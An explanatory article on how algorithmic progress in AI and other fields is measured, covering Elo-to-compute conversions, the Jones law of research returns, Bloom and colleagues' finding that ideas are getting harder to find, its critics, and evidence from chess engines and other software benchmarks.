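# Measuring algorithmic progress in AI, and whether ideas are getting harder to find

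## What is measured, and what "ideas getting harder to find" means

Algorithmic progress is the part of a computer program's improvement that comes from better methods rather than more computing power. A chess engine that beats its ten-year-old predecessor on the same laptop shows algorithmic progress, as does a language model that matches an older one after a tenth of the training. Researchers have measured such gains in chess engines, programs that solve logic and optimisation problems, image recognition, reinforcement learning (where a program learns by trial and reward) and language models. Economists also use these measurements to study whether a given amount of research produces less progress as a field matures. They usually describe this as ideas getting harder to find, a phrase whose technical meaning is narrower than its everyday one.

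### Hardware, spending and methods

AI programs get better for three reasons. Chips become faster or cheaper, so a dollar buys more computation. Developers spend more money on computation. Methods also improve, so the same amount of computation produces better results. These changes usually happen together, so a list of each year's best results cannot alone show how much of the gain came from methods.

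Suppose a company trains a new model with four times the budget of its last one, using chips that perform twice as many operations per dollar and methods that need a third as many operations for the same result. Its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, has risen eightfold. Its methods are also three times as efficient, and only this gain is algorithmic progress. Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, has therefore risen 24-fold. Matching the new model with the old methods would take 24 times as many operations as the last model did.

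Efficiency, written A, is the factor by which a program reduces the compute needed for a fixed result, relative to a reference program. A program with A = 10 needs one tenth of the compute. "Compute" here means the compute used to run the program in the case of a chess engine or problem solver, but usually the compute used for training in the case of neural networks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines A as the inverse of the training compute that a given level of capability requires.

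For example, if a solver needs eight hours for a set of problems in 2020 and its successor needs one hour on the same machine in 2026, efficiency has risen eightfold. That is three doublings in six years, so the doubling time is two years. The continuous growth rate is the natural logarithm of 8 divided by six, or about 35% a year. Because this growth compounds within the year, efficiency rises 41% from one January to the next. Economists mostly quote the continuous rate, which the formulas for research returns require. Dividing 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, by the continuous rate gives the doubling time.

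Real figures can be much larger. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that what it takes to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is nearly nine and a half halvings in seven years, or about one every nine months. They add that a fuller account would also consider what models can do beyond predicting text well, and whether the saving depends on model size.

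In *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods for estimating the returns to research, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out that a software innovation can save far more computing on a large application than on a small one. They also note that the computing needed to pass a narrow test may fall sharply while a broader test sees little progress. Efficiency therefore isn't really one number. Researchers either pick a fixed result and track how much computing it takes to reach it over time, or fit a statistical model that averages over many results. Erdil and colleagues consider both approaches imperfect but better than having no measurement.

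### Elo ratings

In chess the result to hold fixed is a level of play, and the usual measure of it is the Elo rating, after its inventor Arpad Elo. The International Chess Federation, FIDE, adopted the system in 1970. The gap between two players' ratings predicts their average score when a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. If D is the gap, the stronger player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

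A gap of 100 rating points gives an expected score of 0.64, so the stronger player should collect 64 points from 100 games. A gap of 400 gives 0.91, or odds of ten to one. FIDE's official table (2023) has 0.64 and 0.92 for the same gaps. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* describes the formula as a close approximation to the table, which explains the small mismatch.

An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it differs from the chance of winning. In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, the statistician Berg examined nearly 100,000 games between engines rated above 2,900 and found that equally rated engines drew between 46% and 84% of their games, with draws more common at higher ratings. An engine rated 100 points above its opponent could therefore earn its expected score of 64 from 100 games by winning 28 and drawing 72. Berg also found that at large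 rating gaps, weaker human players do somewhat better than the formula predicts and weaker engines somewhat worse.

A rating measures an engine's performance. To convert rating gains into efficiency gains, we also need to know how many points an engine gains when its computing doubles. Suppose it always gains 100. Then an engine that gains 50 points a year on unchanged hardware doubles its efficiency every two years, a steady growth rate of 35%. If we instead measured progress by percentage growth in the rating, it would appear to slow, because 50 points is 2.5% of a 2,000-point rating but only 1.7% of a 3,000-point one. These percentages are meaningless, since only gaps between ratings matter and adding 1,000 points to every player would not change any prediction. But the example shows that the choice of scale can determine whether progress appears to slow. Erdil and colleagues propose using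 the version of the measure for which exponentially growing research effort should eventually produce exponential growth. For chess engines, that suggests efficiency, which rises by a constant factor for each fixed number of rating points.

### Research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) defines research productivity as the growth rate of A, the level of technology, divided by research effort. If 100 researchers once kept efficiency growing at 35% a year and it now takes 400 to do the same, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of its old value. When effort is recorded as spending, the paper divides it by the wage of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired.

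The numerator is a percentage. Bloom and colleagues count ideas in units chosen so that a constant flow of ideas produces constant exponential growth. They concede that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" If a team raises A from 1 to 2 in its first year, to 3 in its second and to 4 in its third, it adds the same amount every year, but its research productivity drops by two thirds because growth falls from 100% to 50% to 33%.

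Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a brief comment on the paper, accepts the finding under this specification but asks why it should be the benchmark. Clancy's review of the debate for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, reports considerable agreement about the data but notes that the finding holds when "measured in a particular way". Bloom and colleagues chose this measure to test an assumption in many models of economic growth, that a constant number of researchers can sustain constant exponential growth. For computing, there is a more practical reason to use it. Going from A = 1 to A = 2 halves the cost of a given result, while going from 100 to 101 cuts it by about 1%. The proportional change is what matters to users, so a percentage is the sensible unit here, but a fall in research productivity doesn't mean that researchers are getting less done in every sense.

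### The Jones law of motion

A simple equation connects effort to progress. The economist Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe total factor productivity, which is roughly the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, and others have since applied it to single technologies:

(dA/dt)/A = θ A^(−β) I^λ.

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency. On the right, I is research effort, which can be measured by people, papers, tests run, spending, or anything else the investigator chooses to count. The constant θ sets the overall speed, and its value depends on the units of A and I.

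The exponent λ describes how much faster progress goes when more research happens at the same time. Doubling the team doubles the growth rate if λ = 1, but if λ = 0.5, doubling the growth rate takes a team four times as large, for instance because researchers unknowingly duplicate each other's work. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main estimates, partly because wages already discount the less talented people whom a growing field hires later. They also argue that a lower λ would change the size of the decline in productivity but probably not its direction, and that a field that expands over decades may suffer less duplication than one that doubles within a year. They acknowledge that economists have no agreed value for λ, and at least one has considered values above 1.

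The exponent β measures idea difficulty, or how strongly past progress slows further progress at fixed effort. If β = 0, a team of constant size produces exponential growth at a constant rate. If β = 0.5, a fourfold rise in A halves the growth rate unless effort rises too. If β were negative, progress would make further progress easier, and the growth rate would rise even with a team of constant size.

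Multiplying both sides by A makes the meaning of β easier to see, and also answers part of the complaint about the benchmark:

dA/dt = θ A^(1−β) I^λ.

When β is 1, a fixed team adds the same absolute amount to A every year, as in the example of 1, 2, 3, 4. When β is between 0 and 1, the team adds a larger absolute amount each year, but A still grows more slowly than exponentially. When β is above 1, the team's absolute gains shrink each year. All three cases count as ideas getting harder to find.

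Now let efficiency grow at a steady rate g_A while effort grows at a steady rate g_I. The left side of the law is then constant, so the right side must be constant as well, and any rise in I^λ has to cancel the fall in A^(−β) exactly. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives

λ g_I = β g_A, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A / g_I.

The quantity r is the returns to research. In the long run it is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. If effort grows 10% a year and efficiency 20%, r is 2.

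This ratio of growth rates is popular because it needs so little data, but its derivation depends on growth being steady. In a field with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is 2, so if effort grows 10% a year, efficiency growth should settle at 20%. If efficiency starts out growing at 40%, because the field is young and few people have worked on it, that rate falls only slowly, and growth averages about 30% a year over the first ten years. An investigator with ten years of data would divide 30 by 10 and report r = 3. With a team of constant size, the ratio is undefined because effort growth is zero.

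How effort is counted matters just as much. Erdil and colleagues give the example of chess engines, where one can count either the people working on the leading engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. Narrow counts tend to grow faster in a young field because they start from a lower base. If efficiency grows 40% a year, r is 1 with a narrow count growing at 40% and 4 with a broad count growing at 10%.

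Under steady growth, the data also reveal little about the two exponents beyond their ratio. A field with λ = 1 and β = 0.5 and a field with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25 both have r = 2, and their records can look identical as long as effort grows smoothly. If the number of researchers doubled overnight, the growth rate would double in the first field and rise by about 41% in the second. Estimating β and λ separately therefore requires a history in which effort and efficiency did not simply rise together. Erdil and colleagues give a rule of thumb that if the logarithms of A and I have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of observations is multiplied by 1 − ρ². At a correlation of 0.9, a hundred data points count as about nineteen.

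### A team that never grows

The effect of β is easiest to see when effort is constant. Suppose β = 0.5 and λ = 1, the team stays at its original size, and A starts at 1 with efficiency growing 40% a year. Since A^(−0.5) is one over the square root of A, the growth rate at any later moment is 40% divided by that square root. By the time A has risen 100-fold, growth has fallen to 4% a year.

The law can also be solved for A itself. With these numbers dA/dt = 0.4 √A, and the solution is

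A = (1 + 0.2 t)²,

with t in years. Efficiency grows with the square of time. The first doubling takes about two years, and the doubling from 100 to 200 takes almost 21. The team reaches A = 100 after 45 years. It has not become lazy or stupid in the meantime: it now adds 4 units of efficiency a year where it once added 0.4. Its gains are ten times as large as at the start, on a base a hundred times as large.

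For other values of β above zero, a fixed team's efficiency eventually grows in proportion to time raised to the power 1/β, so it keeps increasing but doesn't sustain exponential growth.

In the next example, the team grows. The table shows four versions of the same field that differ only in how fast research effort expands. All four have β = 0.5, λ = 1 and a starting growth rate of 40%.

| Growth of research effort per year | Years until A = 100 | Growth rate of A at that point | Research productivity at that point |
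|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 | 4% | one tenth of the start |
| 10% | 17 | 22% | one tenth of the start |
| 20% | 11.5 | 40% | one tenth of the start |
| 30% | 9 | 58% | one tenth of the start |

The last column is the same in every row. It shows how much harder ideas have become to find, which depends only on how much A has increased. Yet progress has nearly stopped in one field, slowed in another, held steady in the third and sped up in the fourth. In the field where it held steady, the team had to grow tenfold to keep that pace.

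### Harder ideas, slower progress and low returns

People often conflate three claims: that ideas get harder to find (β is above zero), that progress slows (the growth rate of A falls over time), and that returns to research are low (r is below 1).

The table distinguishes between ideas getting harder to find and progress slowing. A steady doubling time is no evidence that ideas are as easy to find as ever, because a growing workforce can fully offset the added difficulty. Computer chips are the standard example. Transistor counts kept growing at about 35% a year while research effort rose 18-fold, as estimated by Bloom and colleagues. Slower progress also doesn't establish that ideas are getting harder to find. If β were zero and half the researchers left the field, progress would slow even though ideas had become no harder to find.

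The claim that research has low returns is stronger than the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. Ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero, but r is between 0 and 1 only if β is larger than λ. All four fields in the table have r = 2. For chips, Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 0.2, which makes r equal to 5 if λ = 1. Progress need not slow even when r is below 1. With β = 2 and λ = 1, r is one half, and efficiency still grows a steady 10% a year as long as effort grows 20%. Progress of this kind is expensive, and whether it can last depends on funding for the researchers.

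When people do the research, nothing special happens at r = 1. Just above or below that value, efficiency doubles slightly more or less than once for each doubling of effort. Erdil and colleagues mark r = 1 in their chart of estimates but caution that it does not always have qualitative significance. It becomes significant when research effort grows with A itself rather than being an outside input, as would happen if AI systems did the research.

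## Evidence from chips, crops and the whole economy

To test whether research productivity had fallen, Bloom and colleagues needed fields with records of both progress and the research behind it, which few fields have. Erdil and colleagues quote a passage in which Bloom and colleagues explain why they left out the falling price of light, which they had wanted to include. It depends on research into electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they did not know how to build a series covering all of it. They settled on computer chips, four crops, several areas of medicine, US listed companies and the US economy as a whole.

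### Output and effort in each case

For chips, output is the number of transistors on a processor, and Bloom and colleagues treat its growth as a constant 35% a year. Effort is the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, divided by the wage of highly educated workers. In the 2020 journal version, they estimate that keeping chip density doubling on schedule takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Since they hold output growth constant, research productivity fell by the same factor, declining 6.8% a year and halving every ten years.

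How much research productivity fell depends on which research is counted. Semiconductors made up 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8% in 2010. If each firm's spending is counted in proportion to its semiconductor patents, research effort rises 8-fold. The same method applied to Intel alone gives a 347-fold rise, because Intel had only 0.4% of the sample's research spending in 1971. These and other measures put the growth of effort between 4.8% and 13.6% a year. The ratio of the two growth rates, r, is about 7 with the slowest growth in effort and 2.6 with the fastest. Every version shows both falling research productivity and high returns to research.

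For corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, research output is the growth in yield per acre, smoothed to remove the effect of weather. Yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Effort is public and private research spending on each crop. A narrow count covers breeding and genetic modification, and a broad one adds crop protection, such as herbicides and pesticides. For corn, effort on the narrow count rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, and research productivity fell 52-fold. On the broad count, effort rose 5-fold and productivity fell 12-fold. Research productivity rose in only one case in the paper's summary, cotton on the broad count, where it grew by 1.3% a year.

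In medicine, Bloom and colleagues count the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approves each year. Drug companies' research effort rose 9-fold from 1970, while approvals per unit of effort fell 5-fold. A count of approvals gives a minor drug the same weight as a breakthrough, so they also estimate the years of life saved as death rates fall. For each disease, they multiply its share of all deaths by the average years of life lost per death and the percentage fall in its death rate. They measure effort by the number of scientific publications on the disease or, more narrowly, the number reporting clinical trials. Between 1975 and 2006, the years saved per cancer trial fell almost 5-fold, but the years saved per cancer publication fell by a factor of only 1.2. By both measures, research productivity rose until the mid-1980s and fell afterwards, so in some fields ideas may get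 easier to find before they get harder.

For listed companies, the paper compares research spending with growth in sales, stock-market value, employment or sales per worker, averaged over decades. Among 469 firms with data for three decades, research productivity measured by sales growth fell 9-fold, though it rose at 12% of these firms.

For the whole economy, output is the growth of total factor productivity. Effort is investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but includes software, books, music and films, again divided by the wage. Since the 1930s, effort has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Slower growth in total factor productivity accounts for the remaining factor of less than two. At this rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

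| Case | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn, narrow count | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7.2 |
| Soybeans, narrow count | 1969–2009 | −7.3% | 6.3 |
| Wheat, narrow count | 1969–2009 | −6.1% | 6.8 |
| Cotton, narrow count | 1969–2009 | −3.4% | 2.5 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | – |
| Cancer, per clinical trial | 1975–2006 | −5.1% | – |
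| Heart disease, per clinical trial | 1968–2011 | −7.2% | – |
| Listed firms, sales | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.1% | 3.4 |

These figures are from the 2017 working paper. The published version has a β of 3.1 for the US economy. The medical rows have no β because their output is not a percentage growth rate.

The rate at which research productivity falls is a poor guide to how steeply ideas get harder to find. Under the Jones law with λ = 1, research productivity is proportional to A^(−β), so it falls at β times the growth rate of A. That is 0.2 × 35%, or 7% a year, for chips and 3.4 × 1.5%, or about 5% a year, for the economy. Research productivity fell faster for chips, despite their far lower β, mainly because chips improved so quickly. Each doubling of the transistor count cut research productivity by about 13%, whereas a doubling of total factor productivity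 would cut it by about 90%.

### Disputes over units and inputs

*Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, is the most detailed critique of the paper. One objection is that the result for chips depends on what counts as one idea. The productivity of chip research fell 18-fold if each idea adds a fixed percentage of transistors, but rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number, because chips were gaining transistors over a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues also object that Bloom and colleagues measure gains in life expectancy in years because it rises in a straight line, but use percentages for crop yields and US productivity, which also rise in roughly straight lines.

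The inconsistency is real, but it matters much less outside chips. Crop yields only about doubled, so measuring corn yields in bushels instead of percentages changes the result by a factor of about two, while research effort, narrowly defined, rose 23-fold. US productivity grew about 2.5-fold between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew about 30-fold. In both cases, research productivity falls steeply in either unit. For chips, the conclusion depends on the unit, and the argument for percentages is that users care about proportional gains.

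Guzey and colleagues show how a few assumptions about research inputs could erase the 18-fold rise in chip research. Counting only semiconductor research reduces the rise to 8-fold, the same as in Bloom and colleagues' own narrow measure. If the number of uses for semiconductors also doubled over the period, so that only half of that research concerned transistor density, the rise is 4-fold. If the typical researcher fell from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile of ability as the best people moved into software, each might produce a quarter as many ideas, and the rise disappears. If large, ageing firms have also become half as effective, ideas have become twice as easy to find.

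Only the first of these steps uses measured data. Guzey and colleagues present the rest as hypothetical, and consider it extremely unlikely that the research needed stayed constant. Their arithmetic gives good reason to doubt the exact factor of 18, but little reason to think the true factor is 1.

Bloom and colleagues had partly anticipated the point about talent, since dividing by wages already gives less able researchers less weight. But the average graduate may also have become less able as more people went to college, which would make the wage series rise too slowly. *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) therefore repeats the calculations with a wage that grows one percentage point faster each year. Research productivity in chips then falls 5.8% a year instead of 6.8%, and β for the economy drops to 2.5. Using GDP per person instead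 of the wage gives a β of 2.6.

Ekerdt and Wu (2023) argue that dividing by wages may still not be enough. As Erdil and colleagues summarise the objection, the next researcher a growing field hires may be less productive than the average one. If newcomers are less productive than their share of spending implies, real effort has grown more slowly than measured effort, and the true r would be higher than the estimates.

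Bloom and colleagues also need figures for the whole economy, because each field could run out of ideas while new fields keep opening. In an interview that Guzey and colleagues quote, Nicholas Bloom calls it "pretty obvious" that individual areas slow down, and says the question is whether enough new ones appear to offset that. Much of the argument therefore depends on total factor productivity, which is the output growth left over after economists account for labour and capital. The problem is that recessions, regulation and badly allocated resources also affect this measure. Guzey and colleagues point out that US total factor productivity fell about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and crop yields rose 16%. Italy's total factor productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970.

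These examples make total factor productivity a poor record of innovation in any given decade, and probably a biased one over longer periods. But they don't make constant research productivity plausible. If research productivity were constant, 23 times the effort would be improving technology at 23 times its 1930s rate, and it is hard to see how mismeasurement could hide a change of that size. The bias still matters for anyone who needs a particular value of β or r.

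### Why the US data cannot separate the two effects

With λ = 1, the published β of 3.1 gives an r of about 0.32 for the US economy, so doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about a quarter. Erdil and colleagues compared this with two other estimates from the same data. The first divides the average growth rate of productivity from 1948 to 2014 (1.41% a year) by that of research effort (5.15%), which gives an r of 0.27. For the second, they fitted the Jones law to the yearly figures, adding random fluctuations because productivity sometimes falls, which the plain law does not allow. The best fit has a β of 5.4, a λ of 1.3 and an r of about 0.25.

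All three values of r are close together, but the exponents behind the last one are very uncertain, with standard errors of about 2.5 for β and 0.8 for λ. When Erdil and colleagues refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, λ was negative in six of them, which would mean that more research slows progress. Excluding such cases, the median r is 0.25, with a standard error of only 0.06. So r is fairly well determined if one assumes that research speeds up productivity growth, but the data do not establish this. A test of the hypothesis that research effort has no effect gives a p-value of 0.13, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

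Productivity and research effort rose together, with a correlation of 0.974, which makes β and λ hard to tell apart. By the rule of thumb for correlated series, each observation provides about 5% of the information it normally would for separating them, so the 67 yearly data points give an effective sample of about 3.

Very different values of λ and β imply a nearly constant rate of productivity growth. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 4. Research effort grows about 5% a year, which on its own would raise the growth rate of productivity by 5% of its value each year. Productivity grows 1.4% a year, which lowers that growth rate by 4 × 1.4%, or 5.6%, of its value, so the two effects nearly cancel. If λ is 0.5 and β is 2, both effects are half as large and still nearly cancel. If both exponents are zero, productivity grows at a constant rate regardless of research effort. With a correlation of 0.974,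 there are very few years that could be used to distinguish these cases.

The p-value of 0.13 is weak evidence that research is irrelevant to growth, because a test with an effective sample of three would often miss a large effect. Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes growth in the number of researchers drove US productivity must have independent reasons for believing it, and they think similar criticism applies to the paper's other fields. Such reasons exist, since engineers are needed to shrink transistors. But we can know that research matters without knowing the value of λ, or whether a series that includes spending on films and music is the right measure of effort.

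### Explanations other than scarcer ideas

The trend is less controversial than its cause. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a review in the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, calls it a striking fact that further technological improvement takes more and more research across varied domains. The blog Nintil gives the same reading of the paper and cites a 2020 follow-up that extends the method beyond the US.

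Research effort per unit of growth can rise for several reasons. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may have shifted towards "defensive" research, which protects their market position but improves little. Their online appendix cites work by Akcigit and Liu suggesting that drug companies increasingly repeat one another's dead ends.

The most direct challenge to the claim that ideas are getting harder to find is *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), which examines the step from research to ideas separately from the step from ideas to growth. It matches US patents to census records covering all private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. The data show the familiar gap between research and growth, with research spending tripling while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. But patents per inflation-adjusted dollar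 of research rose between 1977 and 2017. They fell among listed companies, which many earlier studies used, though those companies account for a shrinking share of patents. When a given firm raised its research spending by 1%, its patents rose by 0.26% at the start of the period and by 0.48% at the end.

The second link did not weaken either. Firms whose patent stocks grew faster still had faster growth in sales per worker. The growth left over after accounting for patents, employment, size and age did decline, especially after 2002. Among other possibilities, Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be gaining less from one another's ideas. They also cite Ekerdt and Wu's finding that research productivity falls temporarily when more workers choose research over production.

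Patents are an imperfect count of ideas because firms keep some inventions secret and patents vary enormously in value. Fort and colleagues partly address this by counting citations from other firms and "breakthrough" patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones. Both counts also rose per dollar of research, even among listed companies.

The result conflicts with Bloom and colleagues' result less than the two titles suggest. Patents per dollar is an absolute count, not a percentage growth rate. If patents are a fair count of ideas, a rising number per dollar is evidence against a β above 1 for the stock of patented ideas, but it is compatible with a β of 0.5, for example. A β below 1 for patents is also compatible with a β of 3 for economy-wide total factor productivity, if a given percentage increase in patented ideas brings a much smaller percentage increase in productivity.

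## Records from rating lists, competitions and textbooks

Software offers a cleaner measure of research output than total factor productivity, which recessions and regulation distort. They don't change how well a chess program plays or how long a solver takes on a given problem. Hobbyists, competition organisers and textbook writers have recorded such results for decades, for their own purposes. Hardware usually varies across these records, so anyone using them to measure algorithmic progress has to work out how much of each gain came from faster machines.

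### The Swedish chess list

The rating list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association goes back to 1984. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) plots the top entry of each year. The first, the Novag Super Constellation, reached 1,631 Elo on a 6502 processor running at 4 MHz. Shredder 9, which led in 2005 and was stronger than the best humans, ran on a 1,200 MHz Athlon. The 2020 leader, Stockfish 12, ran on a 3.6 GHz chip. Clock speed alone had risen 900-fold, and modern chips also do more work per cycle and have several cores. The rise in top ratings therefore reflects improvements in both programs and hardware.

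*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that the top rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list rose by a fairly steady 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007. The rating jumped at the end of 2008. The association had just moved some programs to a machine with twice the clock speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took first place at the same time.

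Grace could separate the effects of new hardware and Deep Rybka 3 on the Swedish list only because there were other rating lists. Two of them, CCRL and CEGT, did not change their hardware at that time, and their top ratings also jumped when Deep Rybka 3 arrived. The Swedish jump was roughly 120 points larger than theirs, which is also how much the average program on the Swedish list gained from the new machine. Both the new program and the new hardware therefore contributed to the Swedish jump.

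Rating lists have other faults as a record of progress. At the start of 2012, all the top engines on the CEGT list lost about 200 points at once, although the programs had not become weaker. Grace suspects that the organisers had adjusted their method.

### From Elo points to computing

Converting rating points into efficiency depends on what a doubling of computing is worth. For Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues use the rule

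efficiency gain = exp(D / 142.987),

where D is the gap in Elo points. A gap of 99 points gives exp(0.693), which is 2, so every 99 points count as one doubling. An engine that beats its predecessor by 300 points on the same machine counts as about eight times as efficient.

The rule comes from the Stockfish project. *Useful data*, a page of the project's test results, reports that a 1% speed-up adds 1.43 points in games with 60 seconds a side. Doubling the speed takes about 70 such steps, which gives roughly 100 points. But the developers offer the 1.43-point figure only for speed-ups below about 5%. The gain also depends on the length of the game. With 10 seconds a side, a 1% speed-up adds 2.10 points, and a doubling would add about 146.

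Larger tests on the same page fit the rule poorly. When one version of Stockfish played against itself with eight times as long to think, it won by 218 points, or 73 per doubling. Under the rule, a 218-point win would imply less than five times as much thinking time. The error is bigger for recent versions. With 60 seconds a side, Stockfish 17 beat Stockfish 14 by 164 points from one set of opening positions and by 72 from another. The rule converts these results to efficiency gains of 3.1 times and 1.6 times, but the developers estimate that Stockfish 14 would need about 16 times as long to match Stockfish 17.

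One difficulty is that doubling the computing helps a weak program far more than a strong one. Hippke measured this by having Stockfish 8 play against itself with half the time, then repeating the halving until there had been twelve. The table groups the halvings in fours, so each row after the first uses one sixteenth as much computing as the row above.

| Positions examined per move | Elo rating | Points lost since the row above | Points per halving |
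|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | – | – |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 97 | 24 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 | 403 | 101 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 899 | 225 |

The results for individual halvings are noisy because some of the matches had only 100 games, but the difference between 97 and 899 points is far too large to be due to chance. The figure of 99 points per doubling happens to fit the middle of the range.

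The reason is that searching one level deeper helps a chess program less when it already searches deeply. The program looks ahead through a tree of possible moves, and each further level multiplies the size of the tree. Grace cites an estimate that one more level requires a sixfold increase in speed, so a doubling adds about 0.4 of a level, whatever the strength of the program. A program that looks two moves ahead walks into simple traps, and one more level saves it many lost pieces, but a program that looks twenty moves ahead already avoids nearly all of those losses. In a later version of *Useful data*, Stockfish searching to depth 8 beat itself at depth 7 by 191 points, but depth 18 beat depth 17 by only 52.

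Draws also compress the ratings of strong programs. If two engines rarely make a losing mistake, most of their games are drawn and their ratings stay close, even if one needs much less computing than the other. In *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, a thread on the forum TalkChess, one member reports that the rating gain from doubling computing time falls much less when draws are excluded. Draws may explain why Stockfish gained only 22 points in longer games between April 2022 and January 2026 on the Computer Chess Index (2026), an online rating list. By the exponential rule, that is an efficiency gain of 17% in almost four years, which is hard to reconcile with the direct comparison of versions 14 and 17.

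How quickly the value of doubling the search falls depends on the engine and the test. Alsakka (2026) held one small neural network fixed and found a steady gain of about 55 points per doubling. The Stockfish developers found that every version from 5 to 17.1 gained between 28 and 39 points from 20% more time, with no clear downward trend.

By Hippke's figures, a gain of 97 points is equivalent to about a third more computing for a program near 2,000 Elo and sixteen times as much for one near 3,200. The exponential rule treats both as a doubling of computing. Applying one fixed rate to the whole history of chess therefore overstates the early gains in efficiency and understates the late ones. The resulting slowdown is partly an artifact of the conversion, so it is weaker evidence that ideas are getting harder to find.

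### Grace's six domains

Grace collected records of this kind for chess, Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, optimisation (including logic problems) and machine learning. Overall, Grace found that better methods contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, or between a third and a half of the total improvement.

Chess programs improved by about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. Hardware's share of that gain is much less certain, because it depends on how many points a doubling of speed added at the time. Grace reports one historical estimate of 200 points for each extra level of search. Applied to the years from 1978 to 1989, that estimate attributes the entire rise in ratings to hardware and none to better programming. Grace finds this implausible, and later engines support that view. On equivalent hardware, the best program of 2006 rated about 200 points below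 its own successor a few versions later. Other estimates are nearer 60 points for each doubling of speed. On that figure, if speed doubled every two years, hardware supplied 30 of the 50 points a year and methods supplied 20.

Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades. A stone is the unit of handicap in Go. The weaker player starts with extra stones on the board, and a program has improved by one stone when it needs one fewer to play evenly against the same opponent. Part of the record comes from the Ing Cup, which until 2000 offered prizes to programs that could beat strong young players with ever smaller handicaps. The winning handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year but did not change over another three-year period. Later ratings come from an online server where programmers could use any hardware and tended to use better machines for important tournaments.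 To estimate the effect of hardware, Grace used experiments in which Go programs played with varying amounts of computing. Around the middle of the range, a program beat a copy of itself with half the computing about 65% of the time, and further doublings helped less. Grace judged this consistent with hardware accounting for about half the progress.

Factoring has a long and simple record, but it is the least informative one. The largest number factored grew from around 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits, or about 5.5 digits a year. But nobody limited the time or the number of machines, and the computing used for each record rose about ten-thousandfold after 1990. Separating the effect of better methods from that of greater effort would require knowing how much harder each extra digit makes the problem, which itself depends on the method. Grace does not determine how much each contributed.

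Competitions for programs that solve logic problems come closer to a controlled measurement, because the organisers run all entries on the same machines and reuse some problems. Grace compared the best times on 189 problems that appeared in two consecutive contests between 2007 and 2011. The time fell by an average of 35% in two years, or 19% a year, but the change on individual problems ranged from no improvement to a fall of nearly 100%. Times improved by 24% a year on problems that had first taken more than 100 seconds, and by 9% a year on those that had taken less than a second. Any single rate of progress for logic solvers therefore depends on the mix of easy and hard problems in the test.

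The measured rate of progress depends even more on who chose the problems and when. A set that one researcher picked to illustrate progress shows much faster gains than the competitions do. The time needed to solve some of its problems fell from over 3,000 seconds to a fraction of a second within two years. Grace warns about the same bias in two other sets of figures. Those for physics simulation come from a report arguing for more funding, and those for one class of optimisation software, whose speed doubled every year, were noticed because the software was improving so fast.

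The range of 50% to 100% is therefore less precise than it sounds. The chess and Go results are consistent with it but don't establish it, factoring gives no figure, and logic solvers in the competitions mostly improved more slowly than hardware. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats the range "with low confidence", and that level of confidence seems right. The survey does show that methods mattered a good deal in fields as different as board games and industrial planning.

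### How much does computing explain?

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, seem to reach a different answer. They collected data on performance and computing power in five fields and fitted a straight line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power. Computing power explained 49% to 94% of the variation in performance.

| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation explained |
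|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18–22 | error about 0.3 °F smaller | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | drilling success up 43 percentage points | 85% |

For chess, they attribute the remaining 12% to other factors, such as better algorithms. Grace's range would give methods at least a third.

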